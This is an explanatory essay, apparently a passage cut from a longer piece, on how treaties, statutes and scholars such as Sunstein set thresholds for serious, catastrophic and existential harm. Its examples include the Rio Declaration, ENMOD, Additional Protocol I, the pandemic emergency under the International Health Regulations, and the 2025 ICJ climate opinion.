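# Serious, catastrophic and existential harm in treaties and law: where the lines are drawn and what follows from them

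## What a harm threshold does, and the terms used to set one

Laws allow many activities that may kill people, and legislators have to decide which ones call for stronger action. A harm threshold is the level of harm at which a legal duty, a power or a stronger form of precaution begins. For example, a delivery fleet's vans might kill about ten people every year, while a chemical plant kills nobody in most years but has a tiny chance of an accident that would kill tens of thousands. Ordinary safety rules cover both, but the plant's owner may also have to file studies, warn the neighbours or wait for a permit, depending on where the law sets the threshold.

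Treaties, statutes and scholars set harm thresholds at very different levels, often using the same few terms. Serious harm is grave enough to trigger the law's ordinary protective rules, and it need not involve mass death. Catastrophic harm is extreme in magnitude, but a few dozen casualties may be enough under a statute, while a scholar may require several hundred thousand deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

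### What a threshold triggers

A document can contain several thresholds, each with its own consequence. For example, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a statement of 27 principles, attaches different duties to different descriptions of harm.

| Principle | Description of the harm | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | "adverse effects of environmental damage" | Develop law on liability and compensation |
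| 15 | "serious or irreversible damage" | Not use scientific doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention |
| 17 | "significant adverse impact on the environment" | Assess the impact of a proposed activity |
| 18 | "sudden harmful effects" on other states' environment | Notify those states immediately |
| 19 | "significant adverse transboundary environmental effect" | Notify and consult affected states beforehand |

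None of these descriptions contains a number. They differ in how serious and how likely the harm must be. Principle 17 covers activities "likely" to have the impact, while Principle 19 covers activities that "may" have the effect. Compensation requires the least serious harm, perhaps because the damage has already happened and it only remains to settle who pays.

Crossing a threshold can also stop an activity altogether. Under the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 resolution of the UN General Assembly, anyone who proposes an activity likely to pose "a significant risk to nature" must first examine it exhaustively and show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the potential adverse effects are still not fully understood, the activity may not go ahead.

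Some thresholds permit a state to act, and others oblige it to. Arie Trouwborst, an environmental lawyer at Tilburg University, finds both in customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states do because they believe the law requires it. According to Trouwborst's chapter *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a state has a right to take precautions once it has reasonable grounds to expect "significant" environmental harm, but it has a duty to take them only when the harm would also be serious or irreversible.

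A threshold also affects people who suffer harm that falls below it. States must avoid causing significant harm across their borders, and the European Society of International Law's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* explains that, under the same rule, neighbouring states must tolerate any harm that is less than significant. Raising a threshold therefore reduces paperwork for whoever runs a dangerous activity, but it also shifts some of the harm onto others, who lose their grounds for complaint.

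### Threat, uncertainty and response

Principle 15 is among the most quoted statements of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against a grave threat. The idea is older than the Rio conference. NOAA traces it to German domestic law in the 1970s, and by 2009 Trouwborst had counted more than sixty multilateral treaties that contained it or had given rise to it. The principle has no agreed text, and OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites academic work that identified at least 19 definitions. Most share three parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as harm (a threat of some gravity), uncertainty (some lack of knowledge about the threat) and action (a response to it).

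A threat usually has to pass a test of likelihood as well as one of gravity. *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (Trouwborst, 2009) draws a definition from state practice that requires "reasonable grounds for concern" that serious or irreversible harm may follow. Similarly, a Swedish statute of 1969 let authorities restrict or ban an activity because of a mere risk, so long as the risk was not too remote. The philosopher David Resnik sets a lower bar, requiring only that a threat be plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for taking the hypothesis seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepts that a threat can be plausible even when people think it all but impossible. Under these formulations, an imagined disaster of any size triggers nothing if nobody can give a credible account of how it might happen.

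The second part is uncertainty. Under Principle 15, if the threat is grave enough, states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing measures. Trouwborst takes "postponing" to include never acting at all, since states could otherwise escape the ban by delaying for ever. He also concedes that the wording, read strictly, does not rule out other reasons for waiting, such as economic ones.

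Writers disagree about whether the precautionary principle applies only under uncertainty. In the account that the OECD takes from a UNESCO commission, precaution is for cases where the scientific findings are inconclusive, and regulators should use ordinary prevention where they can quantify the chance of harm and have already chosen a level of protection. Under Trouwborst's definition, a state must act "including in the face of scientific uncertainty", so it must also act when the science is settled. His reading fits the purpose of the principle better, because it would be odd if a state no longer had to prevent a grave harm once it became more certain that the harm was coming.

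The formulations differ most in the response they call for. Under Principle 15, each state is to take "cost-effective" measures according to its capabilities. Trouwborst finds no general requirement in customary law that measures be cost-effective, only that they be effective and proportional to the probability and gravity of the harm. The options he lists range from research and impact assessment to a moratorium. According to the OECD's summary, the European Commission's 2000 guidance even accepts that doing nothing may be the right response.

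A meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread in 1998 produced a much more demanding version of the precautionary principle. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Because no adjective qualifies "harm", the statement, read literally, has no threshold of magnitude and would cover a delivery fleet as well as a chemical plant.

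### Magnitude and irreversibility

Harm meets the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" if it has either property. "Serious" refers to magnitude, the size of a loss in lives, money or land, while "irreversible" means that no one can undo the loss.

Suppose a spill in a river leaves ten million people without safe tap water and closes a region's factories for three months. Nobody dies, and the river and water supply recover. That harm is very large but, for practical purposes, reversible. Now suppose a new dam floods the only valley where a species of snail lives, and the species goes extinct. That harm is irreversible but small by any count of lives or dollars.

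The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate grounds for extra precaution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006). In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), he points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. The factories in the example never get their three months back. He therefore identifies two narrower meanings that could be useful in law.

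One meaning of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns keeping options open. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would lose money today, because owning the land makes it possible to mine later if costs fall. Similarly, a government that is unsure how bad climate change will be can spend money now so that it still has choices when it knows more. The other meaning comes from environmental ethics. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the things people might accept in exchange, though this does not make them infinitely bad. The economic meaning supports what Sunstein calls an "irreversibility premium", a willingness to spend more on precautions, whereas the ethical meaning implies no particular level of spending, only that officials should think about the loss in the right terms.

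Irreversibility does very little to distinguish between harms to people, because every death is irreversible. A threshold based on irreversibility alone would cover the delivery fleet as well as the chemical plant. A law meant to single out the plant has to use magnitude, which is why disputes about catastrophic harm are mostly about magnitude.

### Expected loss, risk and uncertainty

Regulators often compare dangers by their expected loss: the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose that in any one year the chemical plant has a one-in-ten chance of an explosion that kills 20 people, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a gas release that kills 80,000. Its expected loss is

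(0.1 × 20) + (0.0001 × 80,000) = 2 + 8 = 10 deaths a year.

The delivery fleet also kills ten people a year. Judged by expected deaths alone, the two activities are equally bad and deserve the same effort at prevention. If a law accepts these figures but still places heavier duties on the plant because a single accident there could kill 80,000 people, it takes more than expected deaths into account.

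The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. Decision theorists, who study how to choose well when the outcome is in doubt, call a situation "risk" if people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and "uncertainty" if they know the possible outcomes but not how probable each one is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts partial or imprecise probabilities as uncertainty, and adds a third state, ignorance, in which people do not know all the possible outcomes.

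Suppose the plant's engineers know only that the chance of a gas release is between one in a thousand and one in a million. The expected loss from a release is then between 80 deaths a year and 0.08. At the upper end, the plant is about eight times as dangerous as the fleet. At the lower end, it is about a fifth as dangerous, and nearly all the expected deaths come from explosions. The worst accident could kill 80,000 people whichever probability is correct. One advantage of a threshold based on magnitude is therefore that officials can sometimes say how bad an event would be long before they can say how probable it is.

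Legal texts use these terms more loosely. In treaties, "scientific uncertainty" covers doubts about causes as well as probabilities. Lawyers commonly use "risk" for any chance of harm, whether or not anyone can quantify it, and the phrase "existential risk" uses the word in the same way.

### Rules and standards

Whoever sets a threshold also has to choose between a number and a word. A number is a rule, with its content fixed in advance, while a word such as "serious" is a standard, which gets its content when someone applies it. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), rules usually take more work to make because the legislator has to settle their content beforehand. Standards take more work to use because everyone has to work out what the standard means for their own plans, and a court may have to work it out again later. People are more likely to behave as the law intends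 when they can easily learn how a rule applies to their plans.

Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and leave out others they should cover. A threshold of fifty deaths excludes an accident that kills forty-nine people and injures thousands, unless the rule also counts injuries. A threshold of "serious" harm can cover that accident without being redrafted, but it gives companies little advance guidance on whether their plans are lawful.

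Precaution complicates the comparison. In Kaplow's account, a standard gets its content after people have acted, typically when a court judges what they did. But a duty to assess or halt a dangerous activity has to take effect before the harm occurs. An official applying the word "serious" must predict what might happen and then judge whether it is grave enough. If the threshold is "fifty" instead, the official no longer has to make that judgement, but the prediction is just as difficult.

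### Four ways of drawing the line

Most environmental treaties, like the Rio Declaration, describe the threshold in words rather than numbers. Sunstein's definition of catastrophic harm begins at hundreds of thousands of deaths. Recent statutes, such as California's 2025 law on the most capable artificial intelligence models, start far lower, at about fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The narrowest definitions, such as that of the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, cover only threats to human survival.

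These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether harm grows faster than the number of deaths, so that 80,000 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number spread over 8,000 years of road accidents. The second is what a government should do differently once a possible harm crosses the threshold, and how much it should be willing to spend on doing so. The third is whether anyone can apply a numerical threshold before the harm occurs, when casualties can only be predicted.

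## Treaties that describe the threshold in words

Treaties that define the threshold in words range from those that require "significant" harm, which means little more than measurable damage, to those that require an event that disrupts a whole society. The adjectives alone don't show which of two treaties has the higher threshold, because negotiators have given similar words stricter meanings in some treaties than in others.

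### "Significant" harm

The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts who codify international law and propose new rules. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of "significant transboundary harm", such as a smelter whose fumes drift over a border. The articles are not a treaty. The Commission recommended that the General Assembly draw up a convention on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*, but the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed none. Courts still cite the articles and their commentary as evidence of what customary law requires.

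The Commission's commentary defines significant harm as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture in another state, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. Sulphur from a smelter that only a laboratory can find in a neighbouring state's soil is merely detectable. If the fumes cut that state's wheat harvest by a tenth, the harm is probably significant, even if nobody falls ill.

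If any chance of harm were enough, a threshold this low would cover almost every factory near a border, so the Commission built probability into it. Article 2 covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of "disastrous" harm. The articles would cover a paper mill with a one-in-three chance each year of a spill that kills the fish in a neighbouring state's stretch of river, and a nuclear reactor with a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that forces that state to evacuate a province. They would not cover a warehouse with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing the fish, because the Commission excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant.

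The Commission describes this as a test of the "combined effect" of probability and magnitude. The test resembles expected loss, but the Commission gives no formula for combining the two and no numerical threshold. It also does not define "disastrous" or say how improbable a disaster must be before states may ignore it. It describes a spectrum of risks, all of them "significant", and leaves officials to decide where each activity falls on it.

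Once an activity is covered, the state where it takes place must require prior authorisation, base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm, and take "all appropriate measures" to prevent that harm or minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence: the state must make the efforts expected of a good government but does not guarantee success. The effort has to grow with the hazard. The Commission wants a much higher standard of care, and more vigorous enforcement, for activities it calls ultrahazardous, in which an accident is very unlikely but would be grave. The reactor and the paper mill therefore cross the same threshold, but the state must take more care over the reactor.

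### What changing "or" to "and" does

Two treaties on warfare, concluded within a year of each other, use almost the same three adjectives with very different results. The first, the 1976 environmental modification convention (ENMOD), restricts the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, such as changing the weather over an enemy's territory. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026), its ban applies only if the use has a hostile purpose, harms another party and has at least one of the listed kinds of effect, which are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

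The negotiators also agreed on what the adjectives mean, in a set of understandings that they kept out of the treaty itself. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reproduces them:

- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
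- "Severe" means involving "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people's lives, to resources (whether natural or economic) or to other assets.

Two of these definitions are nearly numerical, but the definition of "severe", which mentions human life, is not. The adjectives also mean little outside their own treaty. For the International Law Commission, "significant" harm can be less than "serious" harm, whereas under ENMOD either is enough to make an effect "severe".

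The negotiators made the words easier to apply by adding examples, including earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in weather patterns and changes in the ozone layer. They agreed that any of these would reach the threshold, or could reasonably be expected to, if a state caused it for hostile purposes. A state that deliberately set off a tsunami to harm another would therefore find it hard to argue that the damage fell below the threshold.

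The second treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Article 35 prohibits methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and ..." to the natural environment, and the ICRC's rules for armed forces use the same test. Because the test says "and" rather than "or", the damage must meet all three criteria instead of just one.

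The following invented cases show the difference. To isolate the effect of the conjunction, the table applies ENMOD's definitions in both columns.

| Damage | Widespread? | Long-lasting? | Severe? | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artificial storm floods 50 km² for a week and kills 5,000 people | No | No | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Altered rainfall withers 2,000 km² of unused scrub, which recovers in five weeks | Yes | No | No | Covered | Not covered |
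| Altered rainfall dries out a remote 40 km² marsh for two years | No | Yes | No | Covered | Not covered |
| Altered rainfall ruins farming across 2,000 km² for a year and causes a famine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |

The gap is wider in practice because the definitions also differ. ENMOD's negotiators declared that their definitions applied only to that convention. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, some delegates took "long-term" to mean at least twenty or thirty years, and on that reading even the famine in the last row falls outside Article 35. The storm in the first row might still be illegal under the Protocol's separate rules against attacking civilians, but the environmental rule would not apply.

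The two treaties also cover different conduct, which may explain why states accepted different thresholds. ENMOD restricts a kind of weapon that few armies expected to use. The Protocol applies to every method of warfare, including ordinary shelling and bombing, so a low threshold there would have restricted what armies do in every war.

Later drafters have used the conjunctions to raise and lower the threshold again. *Environmental protection during armed conflict* (2015) identifies four treaties that specifically protect the environment in war, including the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. The Statute keeps the Protocol's "and" for its war crime of environmental damage, and adds that the damage must be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expected. In 2021 an independent panel of lawyers proposed a new crime of ecocide that would require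 damage to be severe and either widespread or long-term. That wording covers three of the eight combinations, which puts its threshold between those of ENMOD and the Protocol.

### Disasters and pandemics

Two more recent texts describe much larger events. In 2016 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles on protecting people in disasters. The articles define a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that results in widespread loss of life, great human suffering and distress, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage. The event must also seriously disrupt the functioning of society.

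To meet this definition, an event must have at least one of the four results and must also disrupt society. An airliner crash that kills 300 people would probably not qualify, because society would keep functioning. A flood that drives 200,000 people from their homes for months could qualify even if everyone survived. When a disaster occurs, the affected state has a duty to protect people and provide relief, and it must seek outside help to the extent that the event "manifestly exceeds" its own capacity to respond. The General Assembly decided in December 2024 to turn the articles into a binding treaty by the end of 2027.

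The Commission left "disastrous" transboundary harm undefined in 2001, and this definition does not readily fill the gap because the two texts have different purposes. Most of the 2016 duties concern relief, which begins when a disaster is under way or close at hand, whereas a state applying the 2001 articles has to judge from the plans for a reactor, for example, whether it could cause a disaster.

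The International Health Regulations are binding rules on the international spread of disease, with several thresholds. At the lowest, a state must answer four questions about an outbreak: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). At the next threshold, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

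In 2024, states adopted amendments that put a "pandemic emergency" above that. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a "high risk" of each is enough. It must also require rapid and coordinated international action. All four conditions must hold, and the criteria in Additional Protocol I are likewise joined by "and". But because high risk is enough for the first three, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are overwhelmed.

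Until this amendment, the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the Regulations. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and began calling it a pandemic on 11 March, but no legal duties changed when it did so. The new category has modest effects because most of the powers in the Regulations already apply once the WHO declares an international emergency. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which states adopted in May 2025, would add a substantial effect. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO.

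### The 2025 climate opinion

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. Some states argued that the customary duty to prevent significant harm covers only direct damage across a border, and so cannot apply to a global, cumulative process. The court rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of July 2025.

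The Court held that the duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. Whether such a risk exists depends on the probability and severity of harm together, as in the Commission's Article 2. The Court also addressed a problem that the 2001 articles largely leave open. One power station does no measurable damage to the climate, so every operator could claim to be below the threshold. The Court held that states must assess the cumulative effects of the activities they permit, and that a risk of significant harm can exist even when it is hard to identify any one state's share. It relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to find that accumulated emissions are already causing significant harm.

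Jutta Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the International Court of Justice calling climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". The court still set the threshold for imposing duties at "significant" harm, but held that states must do more as harm becomes more probable and more serious. For climate change, it called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and required "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention".

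The Court's reasons included the size of the danger, but it also stressed that the risk is indisputably established, that it is urgent and that it affects every state. A possible disaster with weaker evidence might therefore get less demanding treatment, although the Court also agreed that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

Some of the standard's requirements are fairly specific. States must have laws and enforcement designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. They must require environmental impact assessments for projects that would contribute especially large amounts of emissions, and they must sometimes notify and consult other states. Richer states must do more, and a poor state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The advisory opinion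 does not bind states as a judgment between them would, but all the judges supported its formal conclusions, and lawyers will cite it as a statement of existing law.

### Whether any treaty makes catastrophe a threshold

Cass Sunstein says that many treaties focus on catastrophic harm, and gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example. Fear of mass death helps explain why states wrote it. In the preamble, they say they are determined to rule out the use of chemical weapons "for the sake of all mankind".

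The convention's binding articles contain no such threshold. Article I forbids parties to use, develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons under any circumstances. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in types and amounts that suit that purpose. A single dose is enough, so the nerve agent that killed one woman in England in 2018 was a chemical weapon, though her death was not catastrophic in Sunstein's sense.

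The convention's numerical thresholds are for quantities of chemicals. For example, states must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain widely traded chemicals, whether or not anyone thinks it could cause a disaster. States can refer cases "of particular gravity" to the UN Security Council, but the convention does not tie gravity to a number of victims.

Other treaties follow the same pattern, with catastrophe in the preamble and a lower threshold, or none, in the articles. The parties to ENMOD recognised in the preamble that hostile use of environmental modification techniques could have effects "extremely harmful to human welfare", but Article I bans any such use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. In the preamble to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, states express concern about "catastrophic humanitarian consequences",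 but Article 1 bans the weapons altogether. This makes sense for weapons, because banning every canister of nerve gas is a simpler way to prevent a massacre than estimating how many people each one might kill.

A few binding provisions single out harm on a very large scale. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause "severe losses among the civilian population". The ban has exceptions, but it sets a real threshold of magnitude and applies before the harm happens. The 1972 convention on liability for damage by space objects has another threshold, for damage that presents "a large-scale danger to human life", but meeting it only requires states to consider sending help if the victim asks. The pandemic emergency is a third. Sunstein is therefore right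 about what moved states to negotiate many of these treaties, but the one he cites gives weak support for a legal threshold of catastrophe.

### Reasons for using words

Describing a threshold in words lets states agree on a treaty while still disagreeing about exactly where the line should be. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of ENMOD. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, some delegations then tried to clarify or remove the three adjectives and failed. As a compromise, negotiators kept the adjectives in the treaty and put the measurements in separate understandings. Argentina objected to both the adjectives and the understandings in 1976, but because the treaty itself left the adjectives undefined, it could join in 1987 with a declaration that it would interpret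 them as the understandings do.

In the 1992 climate treaty, states agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system, but set no binding figure for what was dangerous. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a temperature goal. The International Court of Justice treats this goal as primarily 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and describes it as a quantification of the 1992 objective. If negotiators had insisted on a figure in 1992, they might not have reached a treaty. States can evidently agree on figures for temperatures, emissions and tonnes of chemicals, which people can measure in advance, but none of these treaties gives a figure for deaths.

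A threshold described in words also allows for new knowledge. The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities to its 2001 articles but decided against it, because the list would be incomplete and quickly go out of date. It observes that the loss of a resource may seem insignificant until scientists learn what the resource is worth, and can then count as significant without any amendment to the text. The duty to prevent harm can likewise extend to a structure that was previously outside the articles, if an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous or engineers discover a weakness in the material of a dam.

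This flexibility has limits. Better science can show that damage is more severe or lasts longer than people thought, but the damage must still meet all three of the Protocol's conditions by being widespread, long-term and severe. In *The International Law of Armed Conflict and the Natural Environment*, Wiheba (2025) points out that many of the rules protecting the environment in war are older than modern ecological science, and asks whether they would be adequate even if every army obeyed them.

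A threshold described in words can also take into account a society's ability to cope, whereas a fixed number of casualties is the same for every country. Five hundred patients in intensive care would overwhelm the hospitals of a small island state but not those of Germany. The definition of a pandemic emergency accounts for this by referring to the capacity of health systems, and the Commission's 2016 articles similarly refer to a state's capacity to respond to disasters.

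Finally, supporters of words can argue that a numerical threshold becomes a licence to cause any harm below it. If a treaty began at fifty deaths, a company could design its plant so that the worst accident in its forecasts killed forty-nine, and then claim that it had no extra duties. Words also permit some harm, which weakens this argument, since neighbours must put up with whatever falls short of "significant". But a company cannot know exactly where "significant" begins, so it takes a risk if it tries to stay just below. An adjective also made it easier for the Court to add up emissions that were individually harmless, although legislators could write a numerical threshold that does the same.

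### The charge of vagueness

Critics of such words object that people cannot comply with a threshold if they don't know where it is. The Commission concedes that "significant" is "not without ambiguity". The uncertainty also tends to favour the state that hosts a dangerous activity, because under the 2001 articles that state decides whether to authorise the activity and its neighbours have no veto. A government that wants a dam for its electricity, for example, is the first to judge whether the dam's effects downstream would be significant, and a vaguer word makes it easier to decide in good faith that they would not be.

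The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* record that even "environment" has no agreed legal definition. Some lawyers think the law of war protects nature only where civilians use it or suffer from its loss, so that a bush in a desert gets no protection, while others think it protects nature for its own sake. Two military lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about a ruined desert and still disagree about whether any relevant damage had occurred. According to *Protection of the Environment During Armed Conflict*, the ICRC suggested in 1993 that the relationship between ENMOD and Additional Protocol I, which use similar wording, needed clarifying.

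A vague threshold may have delayed the response to an Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. An expert committee advised three times that the outbreak was not an international emergency. The WHO declared one after the committee's fourth meeting, in July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died. A threshold of 500 deaths would have triggered the declaration months earlier. But the experts were judging the danger to other countries, and a death toll in one region is a poor measure of that. When the United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025, it objected more generally that their terms were vague and broad.

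The usual reply is that courts and commentaries make the words more precise over time. After a fire at the Sandoz chemical works near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted that it had failed to show due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, although no treaty had defined that duty in figures. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a state does not exercise due diligence if it fails to assess an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border.

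Brunnée, a professor of law at the University of Toronto, believes that the climate opinion takes this much further. She calls the resulting requirements "adaptable, stringent and remarkably concrete". She also stresses the Court's view that a state can break the law by failing to take appropriate action, even if no harm follows. Other states can therefore complain before a disaster happens, and a court can decide what the words require while the harm can still be prevented.

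Her argument is convincing about the duties, which anyone can now list in some detail, but less convincing about the threshold. The judges found significant harm in the case where the evidence was overwhelming. They left whether any specific harm to a particular state counts to be decided "in each individual situation or case". Such decisions are rare. The opinion traces the duty of prevention from a 1941 arbitration over a Canadian smelter through only a handful of the Court's own cases in the following eight decades.

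States can also clarify a treaty themselves, but only if they are willing to. ENMOD's parties discussed its three adjectives at their review conferences, the last of which was in 1992, and again failed to agree on removing them. The UN Secretary-General later asked the parties whether to hold another conference, and fewer than ten said yes, according to UNODA. The understandings of 1976 remain the only agreed guide to what the words mean.

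## Sunstein's threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths

None of the treaties above gives a number of deaths at which harm becomes catastrophic. Cass Sunstein proposed one in his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He defines catastrophic harm by its magnitude and requires "not thousands, but at least hundreds of thousands, or perhaps millions" of deaths.

Sunstein adopts this definition "for present purposes", meaning for the argument of that article. He does not derive it from a treaty, and he offers no calculation showing that the right response changes at 200,000 deaths rather than 20,000. He notes that Richard Posner reserves the word for threats to human survival, so he knew he was choosing one definition among several. Legislators who want to use his figure would need their own reasons for it.

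The figure is also imprecise. Read literally, "hundreds of thousands" begins at 200,000, but "or perhaps millions" allows a minimum many times higher. An accident that kills 5,000 people is clearly below the threshold, and a pandemic that kills ten million is clearly above it. Officials would have to judge the cases in between, much as they do with a word like "serious". Even a past event can be hard to classify if its death toll is disputed. The Haitian government put the death toll of the 2010 earthquake at about 316,000, while some outside estimates were below 100,000.

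### Two principles and the gap between them

Sunstein's article contains two precautionary principles, and the threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths applies only to the second. The first covers irreversible harm and rests on the economic idea of keeping options open. The second, which he calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophic outcome is possible.

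This division helps explain why the definition of catastrophe mentions only deaths. If a dam would wipe out a species of snail, the first principle already applies, so the second does not need to cover that case.

Some very large harms fall under neither principle. The river spill described earlier kills nobody, and the river recovers. The chemical plant's worst accident would kill 80,000 people, which is short of hundreds of thousands. A regulator who followed Sunstein would include both harms in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the threshold would give her no reason to take further precautions.

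Hardly any industrial accident has come near the threshold. The deadliest may be the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam and other nearby dams in China, which killed between 26,000 and more than 200,000 people, depending on the estimate. Epidemics, wars and famines have crossed the threshold far more often.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Injuries don't count toward Sunstein's threshold, however many there are. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, injured more than half a million people, by the Indian government's count. It killed thousands rather than hundreds of thousands, so it was not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense.

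Counting only deaths also leaves out property damage. Posner (2008) uses the 2005 flooding of New Orleans to show that an event can cause enormous loss with a small death toll. The flood falls far short of Sunstein's definition because it killed about 1/250 as many people as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which just meets the definition with about 230,000 deaths. Damage to ecosystems counts only if it eventually kills people.

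The definition also sets no period over which to add up the deaths. In a 2005 review of Sunstein's earlier book *Laws of Fear*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected to an "anti-catastrophe principle" that reserved precaution for potentially catastrophic pollution. She cited an estimate, which she attributed to the National Institutes of Health, that industrial toxins cause at least 60,000 preventable cancer deaths a year in the United States. At that rate, these deaths would total 300,000 in five years.

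Sunstein's main example of a possible catastrophe is climate change, which would also kill people gradually and in many places. If those deaths can be added together, it is hard to see why deaths from industrial toxins should not be. He could reply that regulators can already estimate the cancer deaths and weigh them in the ordinary way, and that his principle covers dangers they neglect or cannot quantify. But that reply depends on how well people understand a danger, which is not part of the definition.

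### The figure after 2006

Sunstein did not make the figure a fixed part of his theory. A companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), already listed the protection of endangered species among the principle's applications, along with avian flu and terrorism. Losing a species may harm people, but it would rarely kill hundreds of thousands of them.

He then took up the broader idea of a worst case in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (Sunstein, 2007). Harvard Law School's summary of the book gives no minimum number of deaths. Its examples include nuclear bombs in suitcases, meteors, hurricanes and the worst cases that people face in ordinary life. "Worst-case scenario" cannot serve as a threshold by itself, because every choice has a worst possible outcome, even if that outcome is minor.

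Descriptions of Sunstein's later work use adjectives to say how bad the worst case is. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), an article about the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, he considers worst cases that are "very bad". Harvard presents *Averting Catastrophe* (Sunstein, 2021) as an argument that officials may need this rule when they lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate".

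The clearest change comes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), an article about how to regulate when probabilities are unknown. Sunstein keeps the name of his principle but gives no death toll and does not define "catastrophe". The possible losses he discusses include costs of $900 billion and human extinction, which some people fear from artificial intelligence or climate change.

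Sunstein still relies on a boundary. In one example, a society faces some hazards with catastrophic outcomes and others whose outcomes are at worst "extremely bad, but never catastrophic". He does not say how many deaths separate the two groups.

For most of the article, though, he compares the options with each other and needs no fixed threshold. He asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another a best of 15 and a worst of −6. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, it makes little sense to give up the chance of 15. If that difference is a matter of life and death, the first option looks much better.

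On this approach, a possible 100,000 deaths could justify strong precautions if a safer technology did the same job at the same price. A possible million deaths might justify weaker precautions if every alternative were about as dangerous. Officials would still have to measure harm to judge how much worse one outcome is than another.

Sunstein's version without the figure suits an official choosing between two known options. It is less useful in a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to its project before anyone has compared that project with the alternatives. Sunstein does not explain why he left the figure out. He may not have needed it, since he was no longer trying to define a special class of harms.

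### Higher thresholds and shares of the world's population

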